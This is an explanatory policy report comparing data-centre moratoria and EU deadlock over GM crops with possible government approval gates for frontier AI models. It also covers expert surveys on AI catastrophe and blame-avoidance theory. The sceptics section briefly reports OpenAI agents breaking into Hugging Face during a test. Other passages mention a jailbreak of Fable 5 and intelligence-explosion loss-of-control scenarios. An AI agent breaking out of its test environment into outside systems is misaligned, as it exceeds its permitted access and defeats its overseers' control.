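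These sums may overstate the loss of computing capacity. Uptime Institute notes that companies typically cancel very early, while they are still buying land or seeking zoning approval. In the cases it describes from early 2026, nobody had yet invested in physical infrastructure. A company that drops a plan at that stage can spend most of the money elsewhere, but the whole project still counts as cancelled.

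Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects in Relae's count, formally denying seven and ending four through zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five. But a local refusal is not always final. Saline, Michigan, rejected a $16 billion data centre, the developer sued, the township settled, and construction began within weeks of the vote.

### Local and state moratoria

A moratorium pauses new projects, usually so that officials can study them and write rules. Oklahoma City's council voted unanimously in April 2026 to bar rezoning for data centres until the end of the year, with an appeals process for exemptions (KGOU's *Oklahoma City leaders approve data center moratorium* (2026)). In May, Minneapolis paused only data centres larger than 350,000 square feet, for six months. In September, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres,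 voted to pause new applications.

Some places have moved to pause data-centre development before any large ones were built there. Nottingham, New Hampshire, approved a one-year moratorium by 1,335 votes to 143 after a developer had withdrawn its proposal, according to NHPR's *Nottingham voters overwhelmingly approve moratorium on data centers* (2026). New Hampshire had no hyperscale data centres, the very large kind that AI companies use, but its Republican governor said she would propose a statewide moratorium.

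Cities that already have data centres tend to let them keep operating. Memphis has several facilities built by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and its council rejected a one-year moratorium in October in favour of a 135-day halt to construction. Even the one-year moratorium would have let existing data centres keep running, according to CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium*.

New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more. The order covers applications that were still incomplete and exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. Hochul has said the pause will last about a year. But the order has no fixed deadline and runs until a state department finishes an environmental study (Foley & Lardner, *New York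 Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026), so a slow study would prolong the pause.

Broadband Breakfast's *Minneapolis Approves Six Month Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026) reports that Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide data-centre moratorium because it made no exception for a project in Jay, a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Towns that want the jobs can divide a state's politicians. GM maize rarely caused such divisions, since few European farmers missed it.

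### The Texas pause

Texas had welcomed data centres for years, but on 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to connect to the state's main power grid and stopped new connections until the audit was complete. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that companies had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. The grid's record peak demand was 91 gigawatts.

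The auditors asked about electricity and water use, tax breaks, ownership, and plans to limit noise, light and traffic. The pause had three exceptions, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026):

- data centres already under construction with an approved grid connection
- data centres that generate their own power and don't need the grid
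- data centres in parts of Texas outside the main grid, which covers most of the state

Builders with enough money could use these exceptions. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised companies in a hurry to consider routes that avoided the grid operator's process. The Stargate campus kept growing during the pause. Oracle said in September that builders had delivered six of the campus's eight buildings, and the research group Epoch AI estimated that the last two came online around 1 November.

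On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits. Two advocacy groups soon noticed that the regulator was still approving some construction permits. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott in November, had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws.

The regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November, after Abbott's office said the grid operator had finished collecting information on community impacts. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* describes the audit as complete, but La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the operator would not present its full findings until 10 December. The first permit after the restart appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project.

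The governor halted the permits and then restarted them before the audit's findings were public, which looks like a politicized gate. The environmental pause lasted eight weeks, so it was hardly gridlock, but Hinojosa could impose a longer one after she takes office in January.

### One project in Aurora, Colorado

Denver-based Vantage Data Centers proposed a 500-megawatt data centre called Trident on 108 acres in neighbouring Aurora. It would have been the largest announced in Colorado and could have received up to $39 million in city tax rebates, according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026). Residents objected to the water and electricity it would use and to having a large industrial building near their homes.

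Aurora's council could stop such projects by refusing to review new applications, but it rejected a six-month moratorium in August and an indefinite pause in October. Meanwhile, Mayor Mike Coffman visited the site and began warning colleagues that the city's rules were "really ill-equipped" for this kind of development.

On 23 November, the council voted unanimously for a moratorium across much of the city. It lasts until 30 September 2027 or until Aurora adopts new land-use rules, whichever comes first. The same evening, Coffman announced that Vantage had abandoned Trident, and he told the residents who had filled the chamber that he was "just grateful that the nightmare is over with."

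Vantage withdrew Trident without any reported vote on the project itself. Months of protest and the prospect of stricter rules may have been enough to make it leave, though it could also have had commercial reasons. Hours before the moratorium took effect, Microsoft had applied to build another data centre nearby. The council also left undeveloped land in the east of the city open to data centres, so even Aurora was mainly deciding where they could go.

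### Measures since the November elections

On election day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The most common measures capped a facility's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, which would allow many ordinary data centres but exclude a campus for training frontier models. Others required residents' consent or imposed short moratoria. State law often protects projects that already have approval, so the new limits mostly affect later ones.

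Denton, Texas, approved a 90-day data-centre moratorium on 1 December, and Fort Worth was considering one (CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*). Some leading House Democrats have called for a national moratorium, according to a November story carried by Planetizen. A national halt would prevent developers from building in another state, which is the easiest way around local refusals.

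### Ireland and the Netherlands

Europe limited data centres earlier, partly because its grids ran short of capacity. In Ireland, data centres used about a fifth of all metered electricity by 2023. The energy regulator told grid operators in 2021 to consider whether a proposed data centre was in an area short of power and whether it could generate its own. New projects around Dublin could not get a grid connection for years. At the end of 2025, the regulator set terms for new connections, including a requirement that data centres have enough generation or storage on site or nearby to match their demand.

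The Dutch government paused new hyperscale data centres in February 2022 and later confined them to a few places in the north. In much of the Netherlands, new large electricity users of any kind now have to wait for a connection because the grid is full.

The Dutch pause followed a dispute over Meta's plan to build a data centre in the farming town of Zeewolde. The town council approved the zoning in December 2021. But the state owned part of the land, national politicians objected, and a local party that opposed the project won the town's election in March 2022. Meta suspended the plan that month and dropped it in the summer. As with GM crops, approval at one level of government did not protect the project from opponents at another.

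Ireland's terms show that a dispute over electricity can end when a company brings its own power, because that answers the main objection. Texas made a similar exception.

### How much does this slow frontier AI?

AI developers use the same kinds of chips to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. If they have too little capacity, they have to train later or on a smaller scale, limit what customers can do, or charge more. Axios reported in May that Morgan Stanley's analysts called public pushback an emerging "binding constraint" on data-centre construction.

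The available estimates don't show how much permitting limits data-centre construction. The projects that Gizmodo lists as cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, about 4% of the 106 gigawatts that the research firm BloombergNEF expects American data centres to need by 2035. Cancellations have grown since, and the $260 billion total for 2026 is almost a third of the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies were expected to invest this year. But that comparison exaggerates the loss, because companies would have spent the $260 billion over several years.

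BloombergNEF also estimated that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*), which is more than half of the grid's record peak. But much of the demand in the Texas queue may never materialize. The chair of the state's utility commission said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* reports a Bloomberg estimate that between a third and a half of American data centres planned for 2026 would face delay or cancellation. Shortages of chips and electricity contributed along with local opposition, so some of these projects would have been delayed or cancelled even without the opposition.

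Restrictions on data centres also affect developers unevenly. National Law Review suggests that they make existing and fully approved data centres more valuable, because these face less new competition and can charge higher rents. A developer that has already secured capacity may therefore gain an advantage over a newcomer that has not. Opponents of AI who block a data centre could strengthen the largest companies while slowing the industry as a whole.

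A council could in theory approve a data centre only if the models inside met certain safety standards, but it would struggle to enforce this. When Durham County, North Carolina, adopted a moratorium in August, one commissioner doubted that the county could even check how much electricity a data centre used, according to WHQR's *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026). Checking which models it ran would be harder, and the operator could move a prohibited model to servers in another county.

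## Does it matter that experts disagree about AI but agreed about GM food?

European governments deadlocked over crops that nearly all scientists considered safe to eat, so expert agreement does not guarantee a decision. AI researchers disagree about whether their technology could cause a catastrophe, which makes it easier for an official to justify refusing a model. But this disagreement is likely to cause gridlock only if several people or bodies have to approve each release.

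### What scientists agreed about GM food

A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private bodies that advise the American government, reviewed almost 900 publications on GM maize, soybeans and cotton. Its report, *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. Animal studies and chemical analyses revealed no worrying differences. Disease records showed no link between GM food and illness, though no long-term population study had tested for one directly.

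The European Commission had reached a similar conclusion in 2010, after more than 130 EU-funded research projects. The World Health Organization also considers the GM foods on the international market unlikely to harm people's health.

In a survey published in 2015, the Pew Research Center found that 88% of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science called GM food generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. The gap was wider than on climate change, evolution or any other topic Pew compared. The association has members from every science, so many had no special knowledge of GM food.

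Experts agreed mainly about the safety of eating GM crops. The National Academies' committee found no conclusive evidence that the crops had damaged the environment, but said that long-term environmental changes were often too complex for a definite answer. It found a serious problem on farms, where some insects had evolved resistance to the insecticides in GM crops and some weeds had evolved resistance to the weedkillers sprayed on them. It also found no sign that GM crops had made American crop yields grow faster.

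The committee avoided general claims about genetic engineering because only two kinds of modified trait were in wide use. It saw no health reason to require labels on GM food, but it said labelling was partly a question of values, which a safety assessment could not settle. A scientist could therefore accept all the committee's findings on health and still dislike how GM crops affected farming or how much power they gave seed companies.

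Opponents of GM food could also cite a few scientists on health. In 2012 a French team led by Gilles-Éric Séralini reported more tumours in rats fed NK603, a GM maize whose authorization the EU renewed in 2026. EFSA rejected the study because it used too few rats of a strain that often develops tumours anyway, and the journal retracted it in 2013.

### Why agreement did not end the deadlock

Mastroeni, Mittra and Tait (2019), in *Political Influences on Biotechnology-based Innovation for European Agriculture*, followed two types of maize through the EU's approval procedure. They worked jointly with the seed company Syngenta and used its files, so their account is closer to the applicant's view than to its opponents'.

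Syngenta applied in 1996 for permission for farmers to grow Bt11, an insect-resistant maize. New EU rules forced it to resubmit the application several times, and the French authorities gave a favourable opinion only in 2003. Other countries' authorities then sent 73 questions and comments. EFSA published a favourable opinion in 2005 and repeated it when governments raised further objections.

In 2007 the Commission proposed refusing Bt11 because of scientific uncertainty, partly under the influence of an environment commissioner who wanted as little GM material in seeds as possible. EFSA reviewed the studies and reaffirmed its opinion, and by 2009 the Commission agreed with it again. In February of that year, 13 years after the application, six governments voted for Bt11 and 12 against, while seven abstained and two did not take part. Neither side had a qualified majority.

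Syngenta's other maize, GA21, tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate. The Czech authorities had six months to assess its environmental risks, but they suspended the deadline three times, for a total of 715 working days. Governments sent 84 questions and comments, 43 of which challenged the rigour or accuracy of Syngenta's work. Austria and Germany, both longstanding opponents of GM crops, sent 36 of those 43.

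Some of the questions may have been good. But Mastroeni and colleagues argue that the EU encouraged endless questioning because it never specified how much evidence was enough. Governments also had little room to object openly to intensive farming or corporate control, so they expressed those objections as doubts about the science. EFSA could answer each doubt without addressing the objection behind it.

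Distrust also weakened the effect of expert agreement. In the Pew survey, 67% of American adults thought scientists did not clearly understand the health effects of GM crops. Someone who believes that has little reason to be reassured when scientists agree.

### What AI researchers think about catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The group emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% responded, and the group analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

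Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the previous survey, gives three versions of the question: one about future AI advances in general, one about humans failing to control advanced AI, and one about only the next 100 years.

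Other surveys defined catastrophe differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and can then revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts by a regular panel of AI experts. The news site Cybernews polled a much smaller group, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

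| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 published AI researchers | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18%; about a quarter said 25% or more |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | Chance of catastrophe within five years, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for each of 24 risks | Over 10% for 18 of the risks if nobody takes further precautions |
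| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | A panel of AI experts | Chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Whether a self-improving AI could plausibly be a major risk to humanity within five years | 30% very plausible, 33% somewhat, 8% not at all |

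The figures are guesses about something that has never happened, and some definitions of catastrophe are much broader than others. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count in the Delphi study even if nobody died.

Worried researchers may also be more likely to answer such surveys. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says its invitations did not mention risk. In its 2023 survey, researchers who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%. So campaigners probably did not produce the result, but some of the estimates came from people who had given the question little thought.

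AI researchers often worry more about less dramatic harms than about existential risk. Portfolio reports that in a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI helping people spread false information, while fewer than half had that level of concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

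Experts' worry about catastrophe has not led them to agree on policy either. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of respondents said faster AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose slower development. Experts were also more hopeful than the public in a 2025 Pew survey, in which 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years.

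Researchers' views vary with what they know and where they work. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least concerned. Learning about those ideas may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to study them. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Company researchers may know more about the newest systems, but they have chosen to work for companies that expect AI to become extremely powerful.

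### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on keeping AI aligned with human values, supported his warning. Hubinger put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

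Others gave different odds. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, estimated about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind at least 10%. Both were interviewed for a series by the nonprofit Palisade Research. Palisade acknowledges that its sample is not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. It found interviewees through its own contacts, and many of them worked on safety teams. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her too, because an AI company pays her.

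At the end of the month, more than 20 researchers published a more carefully argued warning. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. Their paper concerns an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and compress years of progress into months or less. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarizes how this could happen. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but a company could run millions of copies of an AI researcher at once. If those copies built better successors, research could speed up again.

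The paper does not predict that an intelligence explosion will happen. Limited computing hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns from research could slow or prevent it, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). But the paper warns that if it did happen, people could permanently lose control of very powerful systems, or one company or state could gain a decisive advantage over the rest.

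The paper proposes that governments place auditors inside AI companies, require reports on how much research AI does, and have the power to halt dangerous experiments. These measures apply while a company is developing a model. The paper does not propose an approval gate for releases, though a politician might cite it to justify one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote with Bengio as chair, is the closest AI has to a scientific review like the National Academies'. It summarizes the evidence on misuse, malfunctions and loss of control without recommending particular policies. It describes experts as divided on how likely loss of control is, so a government looking for a scientific consensus on that question wouldn't find one.

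### The sceptics

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, but he did not join their September paper. In 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He argued that people were imagining dangers in machines nobody had designed yet, and compared this to asking in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe. He also argued that if developers found that a system was unsafe, they would not build it.

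That last claim looks weaker after July 2026, when OpenAI did not learn what its agents could do until they broke into Hugging Face. But the break-in does not refute LeCun's broader view, because a system can escape a badly secured test without being close to taking over the world.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations are slow to adopt new tools. They would rather strengthen society's defences, for example by fixing software flaws faster, than restrict who may build AI, which they warn would concentrate power in a few companies. They accept that AI can do serious harm, but think an approval gate could increase that harm.

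Others question the evidence for an intelligence explosion. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cautions that successes in automating research do not by themselves show that general intelligence has begun to accelerate on its own. The September paper also treats the explosion as uncertain, but argues that governments should prepare before the evidence is conclusive.

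### Does AI have an equivalent of EFSA?

No official body has to issue a scientific opinion on each frontier model before it is released in the United States, Britain or the EU. Several can test models or advise on their risks, but none approves or rejects a model.

| | EFSA | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | A separate EU agency | Part of the US Commerce Department | Part of the UK's science and technology department | Independent experts whom the Commission appoints |
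| What it examines | Mainly the company's studies of a crop | Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and safeguards | The same areas, and whether models can act without human control | Evidence that a model poses a risk at EU level |
| Must it assess every product? | Yes, every application | No | No | No |
| What it issues | A published opinion on the crop's safety | Findings, not all of them public | Findings, not all of them public | Advice, or a formal warning to the AI Office |

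CAISI and the UK institute can examine a product more directly than EFSA usually does, because their staff test the model itself. They may ask it to find software flaws, check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, or try to break its safeguards. But they usually rely on developers to give them access voluntarily.

When the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it said the institute did not aim to designate any AI system as safe. One reason is that testers can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but can't rule it out. Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, even though official testers had found no universal jailbreak.

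EFSA can also compare GM maize with ordinary maize, whereas AI assessors have no such baseline and have not agreed on how much danger is too much. The dispute over Bt11 and GA21 suggests that governments could exploit this by repeatedly asking for one more test.

CAISI's independence is harder to judge, because it is part of the department that restricted Fable 5. When CAISI published an unfavourable evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, Secretary Lutnick presented it as proof of American dominance in AI. His comments gave people outside the United States a reason to distrust the tests, even if the tests were sound.

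The EU's panel has no laboratory of its own. It can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, and the Commission can appoint panel members to help evaluate a model.

### Gridlock or a defensible refusal

Expert disagreement gives officials more freedom to decide either way. EFSA had given Bt11 a favourable opinion, so the Commission would have found it hard to defend in court a refusal on safety grounds. An official could refuse a frontier model and cite Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, or approve it and cite LeCun or the third of researchers in the AI Impacts survey who would like faster progress.

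Experts' general views on AI risk are weak grounds for refusing a particular model. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction from all future AI may consider this year's models safe enough to release. If opponents used that 10% against every new model, developers could not answer them with any test result. Supporters could likewise call the risk unproven every time, because nobody can prove a future catastrophe. A refusal is much easier to defend if assessors have found a specific danger in the model.

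Expert disagreement is more likely to cause gridlock when several departments or governments must approve a model. Each can find a respected scientist who supports its position, and any that would rather not decide can say it is waiting for better evidence. A single official with the power to decide can choose which experts to believe, as Lutnick presumably did in June.

Under a law like the FRONTIER Act, expert disagreement would have the opposite effect, because the government would have to produce evidence of the danger. A developer could bring sceptical experts to the hearing, and if their view prevailed, the model would go back on sale.

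The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the United States, Britain or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. The order against Fable 5 did not count, because the model was already public. Experts who expected a longer wait argued that companies would choose to hold back dangerous models, or that governments usually regulate how people use a technology after its release.

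Experts can disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI and still agree on the results of a test. But officials would have to decide, as in the dispute over Fable 5, whether to refuse a new model because of a danger that other models already pose.

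## Would officials have reason to withhold approval?

Officials would have some reason to withhold approval, because they would be blamed if a model they had approved caused a disaster. But those who lose from delaying a frontier model are more powerful than those who lose from delaying a GM crop, so officials would also have reason to approve it. They would be most tempted to wait if approval required several officials to agree and the model stayed off the market until they did.

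### Blame and credit

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the American political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians want to avoid blame for unpopular actions more than they want credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore try to keep divisive questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, or leave unpopular decisions to someone else.

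Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) explain that Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, calls people who assign blame "blame makers" and those who receive it "blame takers". Hinterleitner and Sager distinguish what officials do after blame has started from what they do earlier to prevent it. An official at an approval gate can easily prevent blame by asking for one more test and delaying approval. Hood also observed that officials protect themselves by following procedures that leave little personal judgement to criticize.

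A regulator can't count on years of good decisions to make up for a bad one. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* reports research by Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen, who found that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when the data showed poor results.

Drug approval is the standard example. Suppose a new drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and cause ten. Approving it a year earlier would save 990 lives overall. The ten people it killed could be identified from their medical records, and their relatives could testify before Congress. If approval were delayed a year, 1,000 people would die of their disease instead, and nobody could say for certain which patients the drug would have saved.

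In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), withheld approval from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress strengthened the FDA's powers and President Kennedy gave Kelsey an award, whereas few officials have become famous for approving a good drug quickly.

### Carpenter's model of approval

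The Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, treats approval as an optimal stopping problem, in which someone who is gathering information has to decide when to stop and act. The regulator sees a product's harm build up during trials:

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

X(t) is the harm observed by time t, and μ is the product's true danger. The last term is random noise, where z(t) has mean zero and variance t, and σ sets the noise's size. Dividing the observed harm by t gives an estimate of μ with a typical error of σ/√t. The trials must therefore run four times as long to halve the error, and the regulator learns less from each extra month than from the one before.

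Carpenter assumes that approvals are hard to reverse and that a harmful one damages the regulator's reputation for protecting the public. The regulator approves only when the benefit of approval exceeds the expected damage to its reputation plus the value of waiting for more evidence. Suppose approval is worth 10 points to the regulator, the expected damage is 7 and the value of waiting is 4. The benefit exceeds the expected damage, but the regulator still waits until the value of waiting falls below 3.

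This regulator delays because waiting brings useful evidence and approval is hard to undo, not because it is timid or corrupt. Pressure from companies and patients makes delay less attractive, so the regulator acts sooner.

The model also predicts that companies with many applications get faster decisions, even if their safety records are below average, because the regulator knows them better. If a gate for AI worked the same way, OpenAI and Anthropic would have an advantage over a new developer, and a delay would also be harder on the new developer.

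Carpenter has doubts about applying drug regulation to AI. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that drug regulators know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. AI regulators would have to consider dangers that nobody has seen or imagined, and a model might behave better in tests than in use. If the tests can't detect the danger, an official who delayed a model's approval for more testing would learn almost nothing, though the delay would still protect the official from blame.

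### What speeds up drug approvals?

In a 2002 article, Carpenter tested whether political pressure affected how quickly the FDA reviewed 450 drugs between 1977 and 2000. He compared review times with the resources of patient groups and news coverage of each disease. The FDA approved drugs faster if a wealthy organization represented the patients or if the disease received more media coverage. The number of groups also mattered, but the relationship was nonlinear. Drugs for severe diseases were approved faster, while drugs with large markets were not, according to the Harvard Gazette (2002). The study can't fully separate pressure from urgency, since a frightening disease attracts campaigners and also gives conscientious reviewers a reason to work faster.

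AIDS patients drew attention to the harm caused by delayed approvals. In October 1988 activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters and disrupted its work for a day. *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* quotes someone as saying that the agency had not realized it was "protecting people to death". In 1995 the FDA approved saquinavir, the first of a new class of HIV drugs, in 97 days, according to Proto (2017). Some activists had wanted more testing first. One of them, Gregg Gonsalves, later said "We got lucky", because the drug worked. He added that drug companies then began enlisting, and sometimes creating, patient groups to press for faster approvals.

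Patients can even help overturn an unfavourable assessment. In 2016 an FDA advisory panel voted against eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle disease that mostly affects boys. MedShadow's *Patient Advocacy Groups* quotes Debra Miller, who founded a patient group, warning that the FDA might learn only "after we've lost a generation of boys" that the drug worked. The FDA approved it that September.

Officials can also be blamed for approving a product under pressure, even if no one dies. In June 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which initially cost $56,000 a year, without clinical evidence that it was an effective treatment. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals and the Agency* describes the investigation, congressional scrutiny and reform proposals that followed.

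An approval office may also be slow because it has too few reviewers, whatever its officials fear. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, studied 843 applications and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people added to the FDA's staff.

### Blame for GM crops

EU governments usually settle their differences before a formal vote, and most Council votes are unanimous, according to Mühlböck and Tosun. GM crops were a rare exception. Governments that abstained could tell voters they had not approved a crop and companies they had not rejected it, and the Commission then had to sign the approval.

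In 2015 and 2016 the Commission had to adopt 17 acts on sensitive products, including GMOs and the weedkiller glyphosate, without a clear position from the member states, EUbusiness reports. Jean-Claude Juncker, then its president, complained in September 2016 that Parliament and the Council "forced" the Commission to decide, according to WiredGov's *Comitology* (2017). Greens/EFA's *Thirty six objections and counting* (2019), a campaign text by the Green group in the Parliament, asked whether governments were happy to keep hiding behind "the big bad Commission". The Greens opposed the crops and Juncker's Commission authorized them, but both described the governments' behaviour in much the same way.

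Research on other EU disputes suggests why this worked. In *Multilevel Blame Games*, Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl (2020) studied arguments over border control, asylum and welfare for migrants from other EU countries. They assumed that politicians prefer to blame another level of government, then tested whether the division of responsibility let them. Blame tended to fall on whoever carried out the policy, as LSE's *Whose fault is it really?* (2020) explains. With GM crops, the Commission carried out the last step and published the authorization in its own name.

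Blame doesn't explain every abstention. German governments customarily abstain in EU votes when the coalition parties disagree, and these parties have often disagreed about GM crops. But they can accept abstention as a compromise partly because someone else will decide.

In its 2017 reform proposal, the Commission tried to return some of the responsibility to member states. Besides changing how abstentions counted, the proposal would have made individual governments' positions clearer and allowed another appeal round with ministers present (Mańko 2021, *Reform of the Comitology Regulation*). Greenpeace covered it under the headline *Commission revises EU decision making rules in move to avoid blame*. *No More Blame Game* (2017), a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, argued that the Commission was right to refuse sole blame for decisions that member states had helped to make. Governments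 had little reason to adopt the proposal because it would have taken away a convenient way to avoid responsibility.

Officials who left the decision to someone else delayed GM imports but did not stop them. Applications to grow GM crops, however, often stalled at the Commission as well. Gridlock is much more likely when the final decision-maker can also avoid deciding.

### Who would sign for a frontier model?

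If the United States created an approval gate, the Commerce Secretary would be an obvious choice to run it. In the EU, the Commission would probably run it, and a committee vote would let governments abstain on AI models as they do on GM maize.

An official who can only stop a model faces less pressure, because the release goes ahead without a signature if the official does nothing. A warning adds pressure. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, who could ignore the report but not deny having received it. In June 2026 the head of Amazon personally took the Fable 5 jailbreak to the White House. If officials had done nothing and hackers had then used it, journalists would have asked why officials hadn't acted. That may help explain why they acted within about a day.

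Officials could face severe blame for approving a model that caused harm. Leading developers release only a few frontier models a year, so the public would know who had approved each one. If terrorists used a model to build a weapon, accounts of the attack would name the official who approved it. But investigators might not always be able to tell which model an attacker had used, and the official could argue that other models would have given the same help.

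The personal consequences of blame are also limited. An official can lose a job and a reputation only once, whether an attack kills 60 people or 60,000, and may have left office before it happens. Fear of blame therefore gives officials good reason to avoid an embarrassing accident, but little extra reason to guard against a much larger one.

If officials delayed a model, people whom politicians know well would complain. A developer can name the product it can't sell and estimate the cost, and its business customers can show what they lost. During the Fable 5 shutdown, investors and technology leaders warned that Chinese developers would use the time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out of Claude*. A president who wants to beat China has reason to take that warning seriously. When European ministers held up GM maize, seed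 companies complained, but few shoppers missed it.

These complaints would not represent everyone harmed by a delay. For example, patients would have no way of knowing that a withheld model might have helped discover a treatment for them. Refusing approval could also be popular with the many voters who expect AI to do more harm than good.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick claimed credit for an approval when he lifted the June order, writing that his department's work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI" (quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). He announced it less quietly than a simple theory of blame avoidance would have predicted. But he had stopped the model first and Anthropic had then strengthened its safeguards, so he could present himself as having both protected the public and helped an American company. An official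 approving a model for the first time could not present the decision that way. Lutnick also claimed credit before anyone could know whether the approved model would cause harm.

If Commerce, State and Defense all had to approve a model, each could wait for the others and blame them for the delay. Brookings (2013) describes a "blame trap" in American politics, in which parties attack each other to win votes and the many veto points produce stalemate. The stalemate makes voters more cynical and further attacks more believable. The three departments could fall into the same pattern, especially if a different party controlled Congress.

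### Deadlines

A law could let a developer release its model if officials had not refused it by a fixed date. Officials could then keep the model off the market only by signing a refusal, so they could no longer avoid blame by waiting. The voluntary American review, which has a 30-day limit, already works this way.

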